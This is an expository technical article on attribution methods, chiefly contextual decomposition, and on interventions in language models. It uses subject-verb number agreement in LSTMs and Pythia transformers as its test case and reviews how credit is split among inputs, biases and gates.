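# Attribution-guided interventions on language models, with number agreement as the test case

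## Number agreement and the parts of a language model

Number agreement is the rule that a verb takes the singular or plural form that matches its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though the noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular. Language models, neural networks that predict the next word of a text, mostly follow this rule, although nobody programs it into them.

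Researchers study number agreement to learn how language models work internally. They use two kinds of tool, attribution methods and interventions. An attribution method assigns each input word, or each internal part of the network, a share of the credit for a prediction. In an intervention, researchers change one of those parts while the network runs and measure the effect on the prediction. Contextual decomposition, an attribution method, splits every number the network computes into the portion that comes from a chosen source, such as the word "keys", and a remainder.

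In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) describe three things a network must do to continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly. It must recognise and store the number of the subject, carry that information to the point where the verb comes next, and there make "are" more probable than "is". According to Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, the network must also track which verb belongs to which subject, because that determines how long to hold the number and when to release it. In "The keys that the man holds are old", "holds" agrees with "man", so the network must hold the plural number of "keys" until "are".

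### Inside the network

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To compute the logits, the network first computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. If the model predicts a plural verb because "keys" is plural, some of these activations must encode that plural when the model reaches "cabinet".

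Much of the older work on agreement concerns the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads one word at a time and carries a state forward. Lakretz and colleagues, and also Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, study the same LSTM, which has two layers of 650 units and learned from Wikipedia text. Each unit has a cell state *c*, which is its memory, and a hidden state *h*, which is what it passes on to the rest of the network. Three gates with values between 0 and 1 control the memory. The forget gate *f* sets how much old content survives, the input gate *i* how much new content enters, and the output gate *o* how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. At word *t*:

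cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here c̃ₜ is the candidate new content, which the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state, and ⊙ is unit-by-unit multiplication. A final matrix turns the top layer's hidden state into logits.

Lakretz and colleagues work out how a single unit could use its gates to hold a subject's number. At the subject, the forget gate drops to 0 to clear the cell, and the input gate opens to let the number in. Over the words "to the cabinet", the input gate stays shut and the forget gate stays at 1, so the number of "cabinet" cannot overwrite the subject's number. The output gate opens at the last word before the verb.

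Current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector, the residual stream, for each position in the text rather than a single running state. Every layer adds its results to these vectors. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at "cabinet" can read from the vector at "keys" and add what it reads to the vector at "cabinet". MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons work within one position, where each neuron reads the vector and adds a fixed pattern to it, scaled by the neuron's activation. Only attention heads can therefore carry the number of "keys" to the position just before the verb. The model that Yao and colleagues examine most closely, Pythia-1b, belongs to a family whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. It is small by current standards but has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and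 about 131,000 neurons to search.

### The task and its scoring

The modern form of the test comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off before the verb, and trained an LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They called a noun an agreement attractor if it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. The network was wrong on only 0.83% of sentences overall, but on around 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor and 17.6% when there were four attractors.

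Linzen and colleagues also tested networks that had learned only to predict the next word, by checking whether they gave "are" a higher probability than "is". These networks did much worse, and even a very large LSTM language model from Google, the state of the art at the time, erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. The paper concluded that next-word prediction does not teach agreement well enough. But by 2018, about two years later, other groups had LSTM language models that performed close to human level, as Lakretz and colleagues recount.

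To study a language model's internals, Lakretz and colleagues wrote artificial sentences that follow fixed patterns. The pattern most used in later work has one noun between the subject and the verb, and the subject and this noun can each be singular or plural. This gives four conditions of 600 sentences each, labelled with the subject's number first and the other noun's second.

| Condition | Example | LSTM accuracy |
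|---|---|---|
| SS | The boy near the car greets | 99.2% |
| SP | The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% |
| PS | The boys near the car greet | 92.0% |
| PP | The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% |

Errors are concentrated in SP and PS, where the second noun is an attractor, and SP is the harder of the two. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this is because the plural form of an English verb is more frequent, since it is also the infinitive and the form for "I" and "you", and a network that falls back on frequency will tend to choose it. Using decomposition, Jumelet and colleagues also found that plural verbs in this network depend far more on the subject than singular verbs do.

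The task is commonly scored in two ways. Both measure accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gives the correct verb form the higher probability, but they define a case differently. Lakretz and colleagues score each sentence separately, so a model that always favours the singular gets half of a balanced set right. Yao and colleagues score minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the property under study, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" for number. A pair counts as correct only if the model is right on both inputs, so a model that always favours the singular scores zero.

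The second score is the agreement gap, which is the log-probability of one verb form minus that of the other, averaged over examples:

G = average of [log p(is | sentence) − log p(are | sentence)]

For a model that agrees correctly, G is positive on the singular sentences and negative on the plural ones. The probabilities of "is" and "are" share the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so the gap in any one sentence is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Pythia-1b ends training with a gap of 3.48 on singular subjects. With natural logarithms, this means the correct form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

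Accuracy and the gap can move in opposite directions. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% between step 2,000 and the end of training, while its gap grew from 3.21 to 3.48. The errors at the end of training were all on sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The gap is usually the more useful score for interventions, because it shows agreement weakening long before the model prefers the wrong verb form.

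### What the task is good for, and where it misleads

In number agreement, the subject should determine the verb form and the attractor should not, whereas for most of a language model's predictions nobody can say which words ought to matter. If an attribution method credits "cabinet" for "are", then something is wrong with either the model or the method, and a researcher can find out which. Minimal pairs are also easy to make. Yao and colleagues use only single-token nouns and verbs, so that the two sentences align position by position and an activation from one can be inserted at the same position in the other. The outcome is a choice between two verb forms, so a single number can measure it.

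The main weakness is that a model can often succeed without identifying the subject. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, and it erred on only 4.2% of sentences. In most sentences the subject is also the noun nearest the verb. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2023), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, sorted French sentences by how many of five shortcuts give the right verb, among them "agree with the first noun" and "agree with the closest noun". A transformer was right on 98.9% of subject-verb cases and an LSTM on 94.3%. Both did worse when fewer shortcuts worked, and when none or only one did, the LSTM fell below chance while the transformer was still right most of the time. The sentences in the table above have this problem too. SP and PS rule out the closest noun as an explanation, but the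 subject is always the first noun, so a network that copies the first noun's number would score 100%.

Word associations are another possible shortcut, since "dogs" appears near "bark" far more often than near "barks". Hobbs and McCoy (2026) argue in *Collocational bootstrapping* that such associations can lead a learner to the real rule. They trained small transformers on sets of 12,000 invented sentences in which "agree with the subject" and "agree with the most recent noun" always gave the same answer. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules give different answers. The networks learned the subject rule when a verb's subjects were moderately predictable, but failed to learn it when the subjects were nearly random or nearly fixed.

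To remove associations altogether, Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught invented nouns to two small versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. Only the pictures showed whether a noun was singular or plural. Agreement was worse with these nouns than with real ones, and it declined as attractors were added, but it stayed above chance with up to three of them. Memory for word pairs therefore cannot fully explain agreement, at least in those two models.

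English is an awkward language to rely on so heavily, because a mechanism that researchers find in it may depend partly on its quirks. Apart from "be", its present-tense verbs change only in the third person singular. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares 29 languages on four contrasts of person and number, only two of which English marks. Most English nouns also look the same as subject and as object, which affects agreement errors. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) reports surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word, at verbs that were wrongly plural. In English, a plural attractor that could pass for a subject ("gardens") lowered surprisal by about 2.0, and a possessive that could not ("elves'") lowered it by about 0.5. In Turkish, the ambiguity of the noun form made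 no such difference.

Gidi and colleagues prompt their models with a templated line that begins "Conjugation of the verb", which keeps every position aligned but resembles very little that people write. They also discard prompts that the model gets wrong, so their findings describe successful agreement but don't explain the errors.

### Attractor errors in recent models

Transformers still make attractor errors, and in the simplest construction the errors resemble human ones. People reading "The slogan on the posters were" slow down less at the verb than people reading "The slogan on the poster were". In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven transformers and found the same effect in all of them, with surprisal at the verb 2.4 bits lower on average after the plural noun. In a second construction, the verb is in a relative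 clause and the distracting noun comes before the verb's own subject. The models' results differed from one another on this construction, and none matched the human pattern. Agreement across a prepositional phrase, the usual laboratory case, is therefore a poor guide to agreement in general.

The errors also change during training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, scored snapshots of small Pythia models on each condition separately. At first the models favoured the more frequent verb form, which is "is" over "are" but the plural form for other verbs. Then, for "is" and "are" between roughly steps 128 and 512, they began to follow the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with no attractor and collapsed for singular subjects with a plural attractor. All the conditions improved together only after that. The average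 over conditions hides most of this. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Yao and colleagues found a median accuracy of 96.9% across ten training runs of Pythia-410m.

A model can represent the subject's number before it uses it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. At training step 512, the probe was near its maximum accuracy on agreement sentences, while the Pythia models' own verb choices were at or below chance. On the simpler sentences, the probe was ahead for only one snapshot. On sentences with a relative clause, the probe for Pythia-1b was at 100% at step 512, when the model chose the right verb 22% of the time. The model reached only 79% by the end of training.

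### Crediting a part and changing it

An attribution score has a similar limit. The method divides the result of a completed run among the model's parts by some rule. Suppose the gap in a sentence is 3.5 and the method credits one neuron with 1.2 of it. The 1.2 describes how the rule divided the result of this run. An intervention produces a second run, in which the neuron has a different value (zero, say, or its value on the other half of the minimal pair) and everything downstream responds. The gap may then fall to 2.3, which would match the attribution score, or it may barely move.

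A toy example shows how this can happen without a mistake on either side. Suppose an output equals the larger of two activations, both of which are 1. A rule that divides the credit evenly gives each activation 0.5. But setting either one alone to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1. The output falls only when both are set to zero. Networks often contain such duplicates, so a part with a high score can be dispensable, and testing one part at a time can miss a pair that matters.

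Attribution remains attractive because it takes little compute. A gradient-based method can score all 131,000 neurons of Pythia-1b from one forward and one backward pass per sentence, whereas changing neurons one at a time takes a separate run for each. Yao and colleagues therefore treat attribution as a "hypothesis generator". They use the scores to choose which neurons to try, then intervene on those neurons to decide whether they belong in the explanation.

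An intervention can also test an expectation based only on behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that replacing the activation at the attractor noun with its value from a matched control prompt had only a small effect on agreement, although one might expect a large effect because attractors cause errors. The effect was +0.020 at step 256 and +0.022 at the end of training, nearly constant while the model's behaviour changed.

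## How contextual decomposition splits an activation by its source

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition (CD) to score how much phrases, as well as single words, contribute to an LSTM's classification of a review as positive or negative. In "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" is positive but the whole phrase is negative. The older methods in the paper's comparison scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative, while CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

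The chosen source in CD can be a single word, such as "keys", or a longer phrase. CD requires no changes to the network and no further training. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended CD from LSTMs to other kinds of network and reported that one decomposition takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

### The inside and outside parts

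CD writes the hidden state and the cell state at each word as sums of two vectors:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

The inside part β comes solely from the chosen phrase. The outside part γ is everything else, including the contributions of the other words and anything that depends on both the phrase and the other words. If a researcher runs the method again with all the other words as the chosen ones, the new β will generally differ from the old γ, because the method assigns joint effects to γ both times.

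After the last word, a decoder matrix D and a decoder bias b_d turn the hidden state into logits. A bias is a constant that the network learned in training and adds whatever the input is. Jumelet and colleagues, who brought CD to number agreement, write the logits as

zₜ = Dhₜ + b_d = Dβₜ + Dγₜ + b_d

The agreement gap is the difference between two logits, so it splits in the same way. Suppose the logit of "are" is 3.0 higher than that of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A decomposition might attribute 2.2 of this difference to "keys", 0.5 to the rest of the sentence and 0.3 to the decoder bias. The probabilities do not split like this, because the softmax is not additive.

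The hard part is to carry the split from one word to the next. The LSTM's two updates, as before, are cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ and hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ). It computes the gates and the candidate content as follows:

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + V_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c)

W and V are weight matrices, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sums inside the brackets are easy to split, since V times hₜ₋₁ is V times βₜ₋₁ plus V times γₜ₋₁. The current word's term counts as inside if the word belongs to the chosen phrase, and as outside otherwise. In a two-layer network, the upper layer's input is the lower layer's hidden state, which is already split. σ, tanh and the multiplications by the gates are harder to split.

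### Sharing a nonlinearity among its inputs

A function such as tanh takes the sum of several inputs and returns one number, and there is no obvious way to say how much of that number each input produced. Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs one at a time, record how much the output changes as each one arrives, and average over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. With two inputs y₁ and y₂, the share of y₁ is

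L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

Suppose the inside input is 1.0 and the outside input is −0.5, so the output is tanh(0.5) = 0.462. Adding the inside input first raises the output from 0 to 0.762, and adding the outside input then lowers it by 0.299. Adding the outside input first lowers the output from 0 to −0.462, and adding the inside input then raises it by 0.924. The inside input's share is the average of 0.762 and 0.924, which is 0.843. The outside input's share is the average of −0.299 and −0.462, which is −0.381. The shares add up to the output, 0.462.

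However, deleting the inside input lowers the output from 0.462 to −0.462, a change of 0.924, while that input's share is 0.843. An input's share can therefore differ from the effect of deleting it, even for a single function with two inputs.

The mismatch can also go in the other direction and be much larger. If both inputs are 3.0, the output is almost exactly 1 and each input gets a share of about 0.5. Deleting either one changes the output by only 0.005, because the other input alone keeps tanh close to 1.

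This kind of averaging comes from cooperative game theory, where the result is called the Shapley value. *diagNNose* (2020), which describes a software library that implements CD, explains this value as a player's contribution to the outcome of a game, where the players are the input features and the outcome is the model's prediction. The contributions in any one order add up to the final output, so their averages do too, and *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) notes that this holds by construction.

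Computing exact Shapley values for the words of a sentence takes a lot of computation, because five words can be ordered in 120 ways and ten words in more than 3.6 million. CD needs less because it divides the output of each nonlinearity separately, among at most four inputs, which have at most 24 orders. But combining the Shapley shares from each step does not in general give the Shapley value of "keys" for the whole network, and Murdoch and colleagues describe their method only as an approximation to Shapley values.

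Because σ(0) is 0.5 rather than 0, the changes that the inputs cause in a sigmoid gate add up to the gate's value minus 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 must also be assigned to a source. Assigning it to the bias is natural, because a gate that receives no input is still half open, but the averaging does not require this choice.

The share a bias gets also depends on the order in which the inputs are added. Murdoch and colleagues add the bias first in every ordering because this improved their results. Jumelet and colleagues average over all orderings instead, objecting that adding the bias first gives it a larger share that no longer depends on the size of the other inputs. Suppose a bias of 1.0 and an inside input of 1.0 enter a tanh together, giving an output of 0.964. With the bias first, the bias gets 0.762 and the inside input gets 0.202. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.482.

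### The fifteen products of the cell update

Once the output of each nonlinearity has been divided among its inputs, the gates and the candidate content c̃ₜ are each a sum of an inside term, an outside term and a bias term. The old cell state cₜ₋₁ has only an inside and an outside term. Multiplying out fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ therefore gives 3 × 2 = 6 products, and multiplying out iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ gives 3 × 3 = 9, for a total of 15, which is how Jumelet and colleagues count them. Murdoch and colleagues keep the current word as a fourth term in each gate, so the same expansion gives more products.

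The method then assigns every product to β or γ. Under the original rule, a product belongs to β only if it involves the chosen phrase and no outside term. In this table, the rows are the gate's terms and the columns are what the gate multiplies. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, and the input gate multiplies the new content.

| Gate term | Old cell, inside | Old cell, outside | New content, inside | New content, outside | New content, bias |
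|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | β | γ | β | γ | β |
| Outside | γ | γ | γ | γ | γ |
| Bias | β | γ | β | γ | γ |

Five products go to β and ten to γ. The product of two biases, in the bottom right corner, goes to γ because it does not depend on the phrase.

The last step goes from the cell state to the hidden state. Murdoch and colleagues split tanh(cₜ) between βᶜₜ and γᶜₜ and multiply both parts by the whole output gate. They found that splitting the output gate as well did not improve the results. Jumelet and colleagues do split it, and they state that β receives the inside cell contents that pass through the inside and bias terms of the output gate.

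### Choosing which interactions count as inside

The original rule causes a problem for agreement. The plural number of "keys" stays in memory only while the forget gate is open, and the later words help keep it open. The original rule therefore moves what "keys" stored from β to γ to the extent that "to", "the" and "cabinet" keep the gate open.

Suppose that at each of these three words the forget gate is 0.9, of which the inside term supplies 0.1, the bias 0.5 and the outside term 0.3. The cell keeps 0.9³ = 73% of what it stored at "keys". The original rule counts only the inside and bias terms, so β keeps 0.6³ = 22%. The other 51% is still in the cell and still encodes the plural, but the method assigns it to the outside part.

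Jumelet and colleagues therefore proposed generalised contextual decomposition, in which the researcher decides which products count as inside. They write that the correct form of the verb depends only on the subject, but when that information should surface depends on the words in between. A rule that discards every interaction between the subject and those words therefore loses relevant information.

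They admit only some of these interactions. The product counts as inside if content from the phrase (β) passes through a gate that other words (γ) opened, but not if content from other words passes through a gate that the phrase opened.

The idea comes from Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, who worked on a different attribution method, one that starts from the output score and passes credit backwards through the network. Wherever a gate multiplies some content, which they call the source, they give all the credit to the source and none to the gate. They reason that the gate has already set how much of the source survives during the forward pass. The gate's value therefore still affects the credit, because a nearly closed gate leaves little of the source to contribute to whatever follows.

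In agreement, the plural number of "keys" still counts as information from "keys" even after "cabinet" has helped to keep it in memory. Likewise, the singular number of "cabinet" is still credited to "cabinet" when "keys" influences the gate that lets it in.

This choice can leave out part of a subject's effect on the verb. A subject such as "keys" could affect the verb by closing the input gate to the number of a later noun such as "cabinet". In the decomposition, this would appear as a negative inside term in the input gate, multiplied by outside content. That product goes to γ, so the effect isn't attributed to "keys". Replacing "keys" with "key" and running the network again would give a measurement that includes any such effect.

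Jumelet and colleagues define three main sets of interactions. In naming them, they call a bias term an "intercept" to avoid confusion with other senses of "bias".

- **IN** measures what comes from the chosen phrase. It contains the five original products, the two in which an outside gate term multiplies inside content, and, only at words that belong to the phrase, the product of two biases.
- **INTERCEPT\*** measures what comes from the network's built-in constants. It counts every word as outside, including the subject, and puts the network's starting state in β. It contains the same products as IN, but adds the product of two biases at every word. The words of the sentence can still act as gates on this content.
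- **¬INTERCEPT** measures what the phrase contributes without help from the biases. It contains only the products of two inside terms and the products in which an outside gate term multiplies inside content, which makes four in all.

Under IN, much of the complication disappears. The inside contents of the old cell now count as inside whether the inside, outside or bias term of the forget gate lets them through, and these three terms add up to the whole gate. The same happens to the inside part of the new content. The update becomes

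βᶜₜ = fₜ ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ(inside) + iₜ(inside) ⊙ c̃ₜ(bias)

with the product of two biases added at words in the phrase. In the example above, β now keeps the full 73% of what "keys" stored. Under ¬INTERCEPT, β loses whatever the bias term lets through, so it keeps only (0.9 − 0.5)³ = 6%. The activations of the network are identical in all these cases, and only the question that the researcher asks of them has changed.

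The starting state must also be split by convention. For IN, the inside part starts at zero and the outside part starts as the state the network reaches after reading a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker. Jumelet and colleagues report that this worked better than starting the network from zeros.

### Who gets the bias

Jumelet and colleagues attribute to Singh and colleagues the rule that counts the product of two biases toward the phrase only at words in the phrase. This product is a constant that the network adds to its memory at each word, and the rule treats it as belonging to that word. If the phrase is "keys", the constant added at "keys" goes to the phrase's part, and the constant added at "cabinet" goes to the outside part.

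For networks other than LSTMs, Singh and colleagues give a more general rule. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias b, each part receives a share of the bias in proportion to its size:

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

If Wβ is 3, Wγ is 1 and the bias is 0.8, the inside part gets 0.6 of the bias and the outside part gets 0.2. The results are 3.6 and 1.2, still in the ratio of three to one. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) states that the purpose of the rule is to keep the bias from affecting the relative sizes of β and γ. But the ratio stays the same only if the two parts have the same sign. If Wγ is −1 instead, the parts become 3.6 and −0.8, and β is four and a half times as large as γ in magnitude.

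Other conventions treat the bias differently. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes CD as adding the whole bias of a linear layer to γ. With the first set of numbers above, that gives 3.0 and 1.8. Jumelet and colleagues leave the decoder bias out of both parts.

### An exact sum and a chosen split

Murdoch and colleagues call CD an exact decomposition, and Hsu and colleagues say their version for transformers uses equations "with no approximations". This is right in one sense, since Singh and colleagues require the two parts to add up to the true activation at every layer. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, checked this on an LSTM language model with 400 units and found that the sum differed from the true logits by less than one part in 100,000 on average.

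But an exact sum is weak evidence that the split is correct, because one could pick any number as β and define γ as the remainder. In the tanh example, the split of 0.843 and −0.381 is exact, but so are the split of 0.762 and −0.299, which comes from always adding the inside input first, and the split of 0.924 and −0.462, which comes from always adding it last.

Singh and colleagues changed the rule in this way for the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They set β to the ReLU of the inside input alone and γ to the rest of the output. For an inside input of 1.0 and an outside input of −0.5, the output is 0.5. Averaging over orders gives inside and outside shares of 0.75 and −0.25, while their rule gives 1.0 and −0.5. Deleting the inside input lowers the output by 0.5, which differs from the inside share under either method.

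They changed the rules for the ReLU and the bias because the original rules performed poorly on large image classifiers and gave what they considered unrealistically large scores to parts of the picture that should not matter. After the changes, the heat maps looked sensible. On two smaller networks, one for sentiment and one for handwritten digits, the changes made little difference. This is a reasonable way to develop a tool, but it builds an expectation about what the network should use into a method meant to measure what it actually uses.

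The choice of convention can also change results on agreement. Jumelet and colleagues first ran their experiments with the bias always arriving first, then repeated them with all orderings. On the simplest singular sentences, the same network's accuracy under ¬INTERCEPT was 7.7% with the bias first and 69.7% with all orderings, so the low figure was due in large part to the ordering. ¬INTERCEPT was the most sensitive to the change, which makes sense because it removes the biases' share, and putting the bias first makes that share larger. The paper's qualitative conclusions survived, because singular verbs depended on the biases more than plural verbs did under both conventions.

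β is supposed to come solely from the chosen phrase, but Jin and colleagues point out that its formula contains γ, so a phrase's score depends on all the other words. In the tanh example, an inside input of 1.0 has a share of 0.843 when the outside input is −0.5, but only 0.396 when the outside input is 2.0. Saphra and Lopez raise the same concern. They warn that their check of the sum does not detect errors in how CD divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words, and they call the method "only an approximation".

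To fix this, Jin and colleagues use a language model to sample other words that could surround the phrase, record the input that each nonlinearity receives in these altered sentences, and average the effect of removing β from it. With just the two contexts above, removing the inside input changes the output by 0.924 in one and 0.031 in the other, so its averaged score is 0.478 in both. Their methods did better than earlier ones, including CD, on sentiment analysis and relation extraction.

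The fix is less clearly an improvement for agreement, because it measures what a phrase contributes in general rather than in one sentence. A researcher who wants to know why the network chose "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" may want the score that depends on "cabinet". Still, the objection does mean that β can't be read as the amount "keys" would contribute regardless of its surroundings.

### How well the scores hold up

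The parts add up to the activation whether the split is good or bad, so evidence for a split has to come from elsewhere. Murdoch and colleagues compared the scores that contextual decomposition gives single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a much simpler model in which each word has a fixed weight. On movie reviews the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for three other methods. On Yelp reviews it was 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 of an older decomposition method.

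They also looked for reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment from the whole. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. CD scored 0.74 and the next best method scored 0.61.

These results show that the scores agree with people's understanding of the words and with a simpler model, logistic regression. They can't show that the scores reflect how the LSTM uses those words, because the LSTM might well use a word differently, and a faithful method's scores would then have to differ from the logistic regression's.

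Singh and colleagues came a little closer to testing this. They gave eleven graduate students the scores for two sentiment models, one of which had a quarter of its weights scrambled, and asked which model was more accurate. The students did better than chance only with scores from CD and its extension. So these scores do carry some information about the particular network, though the study was small.

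Arithmetic gives a stricter test, because the right answer is known. In one task, an LSTM learns to add two numbers in a sequence, so the credit for each number should rise in step with the number. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that CD passes this test, with a correlation of almost one between credit and number. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), which also uses toy addition and subtraction, reports a weakness in CD. It suggests that the cause may be gates so close to their limits that dividing their values among the inputs becomes inaccurate. The two inputs of 3.0 above had this problem, since each had a share of 0.5 but neither mattered much alone.

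This suggestion is especially worrying for agreement, because a unit that stores a subject's number needs gates that are almost fully open or fully shut, which is where shares and deletions differ most. Unlike the original rule and ¬INTERCEPT, the IN set is partly protected, because it lets most inside content through the whole gate and so rarely divides the gate up.

### Conventions as hypotheses

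Jumelet and colleagues accept that the researcher chooses the set of interactions, and they see this as an advantage. In generalised CD, the researcher expresses a hypothesis as a set of interactions and checks it without any training. A probe also tests a definite hypothesis, but only one at a time, and it requires training a classifier. A purely data-driven method produces scores that the researcher has to interpret afterwards.

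For agreement, the check is to discard γ and select the verb using β alone. Jumelet and colleagues expect accuracy under IN to rise if the network bases its choice only on the subject, because the decomposition has removed the attractor and everything else that could interfere. They expect no rise if the network relies on the rest of the sentence. The outcome differed between singular and plural subjects.

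Saphra and Lopez give another example of a decomposition that makes a prediction someone can check. They decompose the hidden state for two words A and B separately and then for both together, and measure how far the separate inside parts fall short of the joint one:

DI(A, B) = ‖h_AB − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_AB‖

This quantity was generally higher for words that are close in the grammatical structure of the sentence, even among pairs the same number of words apart. We would have no particular reason to expect that if CD's treatment of interactions were arbitrary, so it is some evidence that the interactions CD sets aside are real features of the network, at least on average. It doesn't show that the credit CD assigns in any single sentence is right.

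When β picks the wrong verb, this check alone cannot show why. The network may not be using the subject, or the chosen set of interactions may leave out a path through which the subject acts, such as closing the gate to "cabinet". Comparing several sets helps to separate these explanations, since a result that holds under all of them is unlikely to depend on one convention. The comparison is still not conclusive, because all the sets divide up the same run, in which the gates that hold β in memory keep the values they had when the network read the full sentence, including the attractor.

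## What decomposition showed about singular and plural in an LSTM

Jumelet and colleagues used generalised contextual decomposition to find out what an LSTM relies on to predict a singular or plural verb. They concluded that the network defaults to the singular and predicts a plural verb only on evidence from the subject.

They used the two-layer, 650-unit LSTM described above, trained by Gulordava and colleagues, and report similar results for a second LSTM. The sentences come from Lakretz and colleagues. Besides the four conditions with a second noun, some sets have nothing between the subject and the verb ("The boy greets") or include a person's name there ("The boy near Pat greets").

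### What each word contributes to the verb

Jumelet and colleagues took each word in a sentence in turn as the chosen source and computed how much its inside part contributes to the logit of every later word. They divided this contribution by the whole logit to get the source word's share. The shares form a matrix with a row for each input word and a column for each predicted word. The last two columns are for the correct and incorrect forms of the verb.

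In sentences such as "The boys near the car greet" (PS), the subject contributed the most to the plural verb. In sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets" (SP), the subject contributed fairly little to the singular verb, and words with no grammatical number contributed strongly.

These shares are hard to interpret on their own because each one concerns the logit of a single verb form, while agreement depends on the difference between two logits. A word that adds 2.0 to both the "greets" logit and the "greet" logit can have a large share in each but no effect on the choice between them.

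### Choosing the verb from one part of the activation

Their other experiment, which they call pruning, does compare the two verb forms. They discard the outside part γ of the final hidden state, compute the logits from the inside part β and the decoder bias, and check whether the correct form has the higher logit. They use three interaction sets: IN keeps what comes from the subject, INTERCEPT\* keeps what comes from the network's constants, and ¬INTERCEPT keeps what the subject contributes without help from the biases. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form has the higher logit.

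| Sentences | Full model | IN | INTERCEPT\* | ¬INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| The boys greet | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| The boy near the car greets (SS) | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| The boy near the cars greets (SP) | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| The boys near the car greet (PS) | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| The boys near the cars greet (PP) | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
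| The boy near Pat greets | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 76.2 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

With plural subjects, the subject's part alone does at least as well as the full model. Accuracy rises from 92.0% to 100% on PS sentences and from 68.9% to 98.3% on sentences with a name. This fits with the subject determining the plural verb and the singular noun or name causing the errors. Removing the biases does not change the PS result, and the constants alone never produce the plural verb in these sentences.

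With singular subjects, the constants alone produce the right verb almost every time, while the subject's contribution alone is often less accurate than the full model. The clearest case is sentences like "The boy greets", where accuracy falls from 100% to 73.3%. These sentences have no attractor, so the decomposition must have removed something that favours the singular verb. Removing the biases as well lowers accuracy on SP sentences to 60.5%, not far above chance.

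Jumelet and colleagues infer that the network treats singular and plural differently. Its constants already favour the singular, so a singular subject needs to contribute little, whereas a plural subject has to outweigh them. The near-perfect scores of INTERCEPT\* on singular sentences are not evidence of skill, because a rule that always chooses the singular would score 100% on them and 0% on plural sentences.

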